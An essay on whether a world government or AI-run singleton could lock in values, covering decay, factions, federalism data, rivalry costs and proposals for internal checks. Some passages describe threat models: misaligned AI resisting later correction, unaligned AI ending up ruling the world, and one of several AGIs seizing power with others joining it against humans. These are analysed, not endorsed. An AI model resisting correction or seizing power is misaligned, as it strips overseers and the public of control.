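The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a world government could keep its values unchanged. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can already last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die of old age either, but it changes and decays. So an AI that couldn't die would not necessarily keep its original aims, or take over the world. Hanson also doubts that one AI could suddenly become far more powerful than everyone else.

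Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* explains how such decay happens. As programmers add features to a large program, parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other, and further changes get harder until someone replaces the program. Legal systems become tangled similarly, although a ruler occasionally tidies them up, as Justinian did with Roman law. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries with only a few firms innovate less. In an open industry, new competitors can make up for the decay of old firms, but a world government would have no competitors.

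This is a good reason to expect a world government to become rigid and inefficient, but a rigid government may still survive. People discard old software because they can replace it with something better. Hanson cites research showing that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, so slower growth need not mean an earlier death. He also grants that a government without rivals would be freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself. A tyrant might benefit from a tangled system that nobody can change. Decay would bring him down only if it weakened his regime faster than it weakened his opponents, who would live in the same decaying economy.

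### Factions and shared mistakes

Even rulers with identical minds might come into conflict. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that many human goals are about oneself, so copies of one person might each pursue their own happiness and clash. Each copy of Stalin might want to be in charge, and each would have reason to fear the others because it would know how Stalin dealt with rivals.

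A regime could avoid this by using AI systems with no personal ambitions. AI systems in distant places might still come to interpret the regime's aims differently, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest a central authority to settle what the aims mean. It could consist of several interpreters, who would resolve their differences before anyone acted on their ruling. MacAskill adds that a future dictator might design his subjects to support him, so he wouldn't need to watch them. These measures would remove the usual reasons for coups and revolts if the designers made no serious mistakes.

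But serious mistakes might be hard to notice. Keeping many copies of a system protects it only against independent errors. If every copy has the same flaw and the same situation triggers it, they will all make the same mistake, and a vote among them won't catch it. Checking an AI against its original version can show whether it still believes what the founders believed, but not whether the founders were right. A world government would also have no outside countries to compare itself with, as Soviet leaders did when they saw how far behind they were in computing.

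Hanson suggests in *Dangers of Competent Governance* (Overcoming Bias) that strong governments facing little competition could let their cultures drift into harmful habits. He expects better-adapted places to gain ground in the long run, but a uniform world state might have none.

People disagree about whether this ignorance would shorten or lengthen a regime's life. A commenter on Overcoming Bias predicts "rapid rot and disastrous collapse", because organisations learn how well they are doing by comparing themselves with others. A reader of Econlib expects the regime to last longer. He notes that ancient Egypt lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change, and says that people under a world government would have nothing better to compare it with. Egypt only partly supports him, because rule by pharaohs kept returning but their dynasties fell to civil wars and foreign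 conquerors.

A mistake would end a well-prepared world government only if it were disastrous everywhere at once, because the government could otherwise rebuild from copies stored elsewhere. MacAskill also expects advanced AI to predict the results of policies much better than people can. Natural disasters would rarely be large enough to end such a government. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse without recovery. At that rate a civilisation would last a million years on average, and one run by machines that didn't need crops might last longer. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about hacking, because a world with centralised power might have weaknesses that a more divided world wouldn't. An attack that worked against one copy of a government's AI might work against all of them.

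### AI that is not quite loyal

Nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI will have the aims its builders intended, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. If an AI enforced a constitution for a million years, a hidden flaw could surface at any point in that time. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. AI of roughly human ability would be enough for its purposes, and the institution could accept small differences between the AI's aims and its own. It could also use slow and expensive methods of checking, because no rival would overtake it in the meantime.

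The lack of outsiders would help the regime here, but perhaps too late. It would need loyal AI to become dominant, when it would still have competitors and reasons to hurry. If it took power with flawed AI systems, they might resist later correction.

If a dictator's AI systems were disloyal, his subjects would not necessarily regain their freedom. Finnveden and colleagues think that if the alignment problem remained unsolved, AI systems with aims of their own would probably end up ruling the world. The dictator would then lose power without his subjects gaining any. Imperfect alignment is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a particular ruler's plans would last, but a much weaker reason to expect that people could ever govern themselves again.

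### A ruler who changes his mind

A ruler could still end a regime that no one else could overthrow. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power, or think hard about his values and change them. If the dictator had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year, he could expect to rule for about a thousand years, far less than the millions of years for which his AI systems might keep the regime going without him. A longer life would give him more time to reconsider, but it would also prevent a milder successor from taking over.

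MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely than other people to change his mind for the better. People often improve their moral views because others argue with them, but a dictator need never listen to anyone who disagrees. Those who seek absolute power are also more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Some rulers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their beliefs. Althaus similarly fears that religious and political fanatics might regard losing their faith as the greatest possible evil, and use AGI to make the world fit their beliefs instead of correcting those beliefs.

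A ruler who worried that his resolve might weaken could order his AI systems to ignore any later change of mind. He could not then correct even a mistake he recognised. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose this, although a single ruler would be enough.

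## Proposals for checks inside a single world order, and the costs of rivalry

Rival states give people somewhere to flee and other governments to compare their own with, but they also fight wars and build weapons against one another. A single world order would end that rivalry, which is a serious argument for it. Some supporters hope it could also provide substitutes for the outside checks it would remove.

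### What rivalry costs

Bostrom bases his case for a singleton on problems that independent states may be unable to solve, because each does better by competing. Arms races use up wealth even when nobody fights, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction. A race to colonise space could also be ruinous. Robin Hanson modelled one and predicted that, without a singleton, the competitors would burn up the resources they were competing for. If settlers who spend everything on speed always reach each new star first, those who stop to build anything will fall behind.

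Bostrom also sees no firm reason to expect evolution to favour what people value. If digital minds that worked without rest or pleasure could do any job more cheaply than others, they might gradually replace everyone else, and a state that held back would fall behind. A singleton could change the rules so that other kinds of mind prospered too. If it existed before a breakthrough such as superintelligence, it could also share out gains that one state or small group might otherwise keep.

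*Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a world government could meet a pandemic with one strategy instead of a mess of national ones. A commenter objects that wars between states might become civil wars within one state. The philosopher John Rawls similarly thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions kept fighting for their freedom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

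In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race between the United States and China to build AGI could go wrong in three ways. The side that starts the race might lose it. The race might cause a war, partly because inspectors can count missiles but not measure an AI's abilities, so both governments could believe they would win. A government might also fire its nuclear weapons early in a crisis because it feared an enemy's AI could find its submarines, even if the fear was baseless. Finally, each side might neglect safety to stay ahead, until humans lost control of AI altogether.

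Rivalry can therefore destroy outside checks as well as provide them. The winner of the race, or a superintelligence that had escaped control, might rule everyone else. But Rendall and colleagues don't conclude that the world needs a single government. They want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking China, which they think is not yet determined to race to superintelligence.

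### Somin's case against world government

In an essay for the Cato Institute, Ilya Somin opposes world government, although he dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders. He values migration because it lets people "vote with their feet". People who move to another country get the government they chose, so they have good reason to learn about the places they might move to. Voters have little reason to study policy, because a single ballot almost never decides an election. Somin expects a world democracy to make voters' ignorance worse, because they would have to judge policies for continents they knew nothing about.

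He also argues that states adopt better policies and restrain their taxes because they compete for businesses and workers. His example is a plan for a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational firms. About 140 governments have endorsed it, but he expects that many will not pass the necessary laws. A world government could impose it on everyone. Whether imposing it would be bad depends on what governments do with the money.

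Supporters of world government often say that it would prevent nuclear war. Somin replies that fear of retaliation has helped prevent nuclear war since 1945, and that nobody could retaliate against a tyranny that held all the nuclear weapons. Such a tyranny might destroy one rebellious city as a warning to the others.

His most serious worry is that a world democracy would become a dictatorship. He supposes that the risk is 1 per cent a year and calculates a risk of 37 per cent over a century. But 37 per cent is the chance that the democracy survives the century (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). The chance that it falls is about 63 per cent, which makes his argument stronger. To keep the risk over a century below 10 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 per cent.

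Dividing the world into ten separate democracies, each with the same yearly risk of falling, would leave each person's risk of living under a dictatorship unchanged. If none that fell ever recovered, about six would be dictatorships after a century. But if their fates were independent, the chance that all ten would fall in that time would be only about 1 per cent, so a free country would very likely remain somewhere. Democracies tend to fall in waves, so the real chance of losing all ten would be higher.

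### Variety that the centre permits

Several proposals would try to reproduce outside checks within a single order.

| Proposal | What it could reproduce | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate variety among regions | Outside benchmarks | The central authority |
| A federation with free movement | Emigration, havens and benchmarks, against regional governments | Federal courts and the central government |
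| Voluntary communities under a minimal state | Emigration and benchmarks | The minimal state |
| Shared, temporary control of an AGI project | Some of the pressure of military competition | The member governments |
| Exit rights guarded by AI | Emigration, havens and benchmarks | The AI |

*Singleton* points out that such a safeguard could make a singleton better without making it worth having. Suppose that a world government would reduce the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points, and that permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. A safeguard would then make the difference only if it brought the risk of tyranny from above 10 per cent to below it. Cutting the risk from 30 to 20 per cent would not be enough, and cutting it from 8 to 4 per cent would improve a world government that was already worth having.

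The internal variety that Bostrom suggests could also arise without human planners. He thinks a machine singleton might use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep those that work, to increase diversity if that served its goals. But any singleton that kept its regions different would be protecting people from its own power, and it could later decide to stop.

Hong Kong shows how this can happen. Britain returned the city to China in 1997 under a treaty that promised to preserve its way of life for fifty years. The city kept its own courts and a free press, and its shops sold books that the mainland banned, so it was a benchmark and a partial haven inside a one-party state. In 2020 the Chinese government imposed a national security law on it, and within a year *Apple Daily*, its best-known pro-democracy newspaper, had closed. Britain couldn't make China keep its promise,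 but it opened a new visa route. More than 100,000 people from Hong Kong used it, an option that a singleton's subjects wouldn't have.

### Free movement in a federation

Somin concedes that a world federation might give people more choice than they have now, because it could remove the barriers that nations put up against immigrants and let people move freely between its units. Someone in a badly run country could then move to a well-run one without its permission, and regional rulers would have more reason to govern well. He doubts that this would happen, since many governments restrict movement even within their own borders.

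Free movement within a world federation would restrain its member governments much more than its central government. Before the American Civil War, enslaved people could escape to states that had abolished slavery, but the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required people in those states to help return them. Thousands of black Americans left the northern states for Canada because federal law had made those states unsafe.

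Somin also expects the limits on a world federation's central government to erode, citing the histories of the United States, Canada and Australia. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, measured shifts in power between the centre and the member units in those three countries, Germany, India and Switzerland. For each decade up to 2010, they scored how far each level controlled 22 policy areas, on a scale from 1 to 7. The centre gained power in five of the six federations. In Australia and Switzerland, every change in lawmaking power favoured the centre, as did 89 per cent of such changes in the United States.

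Canada was the exception, although it is one of Somin's three examples. It started as the most centralised of the four older federations and ended as the least centralised of all six. Dardanelli and colleagues also found only mild support for the idea, stressed by Somin, that wars and economic crises drive centralisation. Central governments often gained power without a crisis, and more than three-quarters of the changes in law-making were of a single point on their scale. People may be slower to resist a loss of autonomy that comes in such small steps.

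Constitutional safeguards made little difference to how much federations centralised. Australia and Switzerland require voters to approve constitutional amendments, and leave to their states or cantons any powers that the constitution doesn't give to the central government. Yet they were among the federations that centralised most. Canada seems to have resisted centralisation mainly because it contains two nations. Its provinces are also few and mostly large, and people identify strongly with them.

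A world federation would contain far more nations than Canada, so it might resist centralisation even better. But Quebec could also threaten to leave Canada. In 1995, 49.4 per cent of its voters backed sovereignty, and a slightly higher share could have broken up the country. By definition, a region of a singleton could not make that threat. Canada's example therefore gives some hope for a loose world federation, but less for one that had become a singleton.

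A federation can centralise and stay democratic, however, as Switzerland and Australia did. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2023), in *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations*, studied five federations that had alternated between democracy and authoritarian rule: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. Centralisation was again the main long-term trend, with Pakistan the clearest exception, but authoritarian governments did not always centralise.

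By 2020 the regions in these five countries had about as much say over policy as regions in the steadier democracies. Dardanelli's *Federalism and Regime Change* reports, however, that the central government still manipulated regional elections in most of them. A region can keep wide powers to make its own laws while the central government decides who gets to make them. That kind of autonomy would be of little use to people hoping to escape the central government.

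### Nozick's communities

The philosopher Robert Nozick wanted people to have many more choices than a federation's existing regions could offer. He argued in 1974 that no single society could be best for everyone, since people as different as Socrates, Picasso and Elizabeth Taylor would not want the same kind of life. As the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains, he proposed a framework in which anyone could start or leave a community. Some communities might be communes, others capitalist or religious. A minimal state above them would protect everyone's rights and otherwise leave the communities alone.

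Nozick thought that competition for members would make communities treat people well. If a doctor's presence is worth 100 to each of several communities and one offers her 60, another will offer 70, and the bidding will continue until she gets nearly 100. But by the same reasoning, someone whose presence is worth 5 would get at most 5. If AI doctors became cheap, communities might not bid much for the human doctor either.

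Even a minimal state that sincerely tried would find it hard to guarantee exit. A community might have paid for someone's training on the understanding that she would stay and use it there. It might want to punish her for a crime before she left, or keep its children from learning that other communities existed. The state would have to settle these disputes. Its taxes might also ruin communities that chose to produce little. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes these objections from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who concludes that such a state is badly suited to guarding the framework and thinks that having no state at all would be better.

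Nozick's framework gives people emigration and benchmarks as checks on their communities, but not on the state above them. He deliberately left aside how to control that state, saying he had nothing to add to existing ideas such as the separation of powers. If a world state of this kind became oppressive, moving to another community would not help, because the same state would enforce the rules there too.

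### Control that expires

Forethought's William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest limits on an AGI project that might become a world government. Several democracies would govern the project together under an interim agreement and would have to negotiate a new one after a set number of years. MacAskill and Hadshar hope that people would design a better permanent government once they had AGI to help them think.

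Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, because AGI could make rapid population growth possible. If two members each had 100 million citizens and one created 900 million digital citizens, giving every citizen a vote would give that member 91 per cent of their combined votes. MacAskill and Hadshar also reject giving each country one vote, because each person in about a hundred small countries would then have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American.

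Their precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a group of countries founded in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States began with a majority of the votes and accepted a smaller share when permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in the 1970s. But a government that controlled a superintelligence would be giving up much more than the United States did. Giving up votes in Intelsat did not put American security at risk, and keeping a majority would not have let the United States disarm the other members.

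Shared control reproduces some of the pressure that rival states put on each other, but only while the members can still act independently. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that, by default, the project's governing board would be able to rewrite the AI's constitution. If a majority of the board decided not to give up power on the agreed date, the other members would need some way to stop them, and their own armies might no longer be strong enough. MacAskill and Hadshar hold their proposals only weakly and have not weighed them against every other consideration.

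Countries outside the project would face the same difficulty. MacAskill and Hadshar want them to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, partly so that they don't steal the AI or attack the project. A similar concern arose in 1949, when the American journalist Clarence Streit helped form a committee that wanted a federal union of democracies, which others could join as they became free. The Soviet leadership condemned it as a Cold War move, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

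### A machine that guards the exits

An AI, rather than a government, could guarantee the right to leave. Bostrom doesn't mention exit rights, but the background conditions his machine singleton enforces could require that anyone may leave any region, that some region must admit them, and that no ruler may pursue them there. This would provide emigration, havens and benchmarks more reliably than the present world does, since many people now have no country willing to take them.

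A right to leave enforced by a machine would not restore military competition, and it would protect people only from human rulers. If those rulers could change the machine's instructions, a bad government could remove the right as easily as it could repeal a law. People would have no remedy for a badly written rule if nobody could change the instructions. For example, if every region could expel newcomers for serious crimes, a region might classify criticism as a serious crime. The designers would have to foresee such abuses or trust the machine to recognise them, and no outside power could correct the machine if it made a mistake.

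### Keeping several powers

Another approach is to reduce the dangers of rivalry without creating a single supreme authority. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would divide final authority between a world body and states, according to the matter being decided. The political scientist Daniel Deudney prefers rules by which states restrain one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both as alternatives to a centralised world state. Under either plan, some outsiders would remain if part of the system went bad.

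Somin thinks that a few major powers can solve most global problems by agreement, because when only five or so matter, each knows that the deal will collapse if it cheats. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. But each party has to be able to check whether the others are keeping the deal. Scientists can measure ozone-destroying gases in the air. Training a dangerous AI could be harder to detect, because a government might do it in a data centre that looks like any other.

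There are also few leading AI powers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. It recommends that middle-sized economies, which it calls bridge powers, build advanced AI together, because otherwise they must either depend on foreign systems or use fewer of them and become weaker. The *Blueprint* argues that their combined computing capacity would probably be enough to compete.

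Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks trends in 2025 and early 2026, such as a boom in defence technology, may make the AI industry more divided anyway, which would make it harder for one or two countries to dominate. The institute expects this to reduce those countries' power to exploit others' dependence on them, but warns that it may bring new risks.

A third group of countries with its own advanced AI could preserve all four outside checks. It could resist an attack, take in emigrants, shelter exiles from the United States or China, and show how a different society uses the same technology. But it would also compete in the race that Rendall and colleagues fear. If it lagged too far behind, it might add to the pressure to hurry without being strong enough to protect anyone.

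Some people hope to keep AI systems in check by playing several AGIs against one another. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) warns that this might fail if even one of them stood to gain by seizing power, because its attempt could draw the others into a conflict. If each of ten AGIs had an independent 5 per cent chance of having such an incentive, the chance that at least one did would be about 40 per cent. The others might stop it, as alliances of states have sometimes stopped a conqueror, but they might also join it against humans, in which case ten AGIs would be no safer than one.
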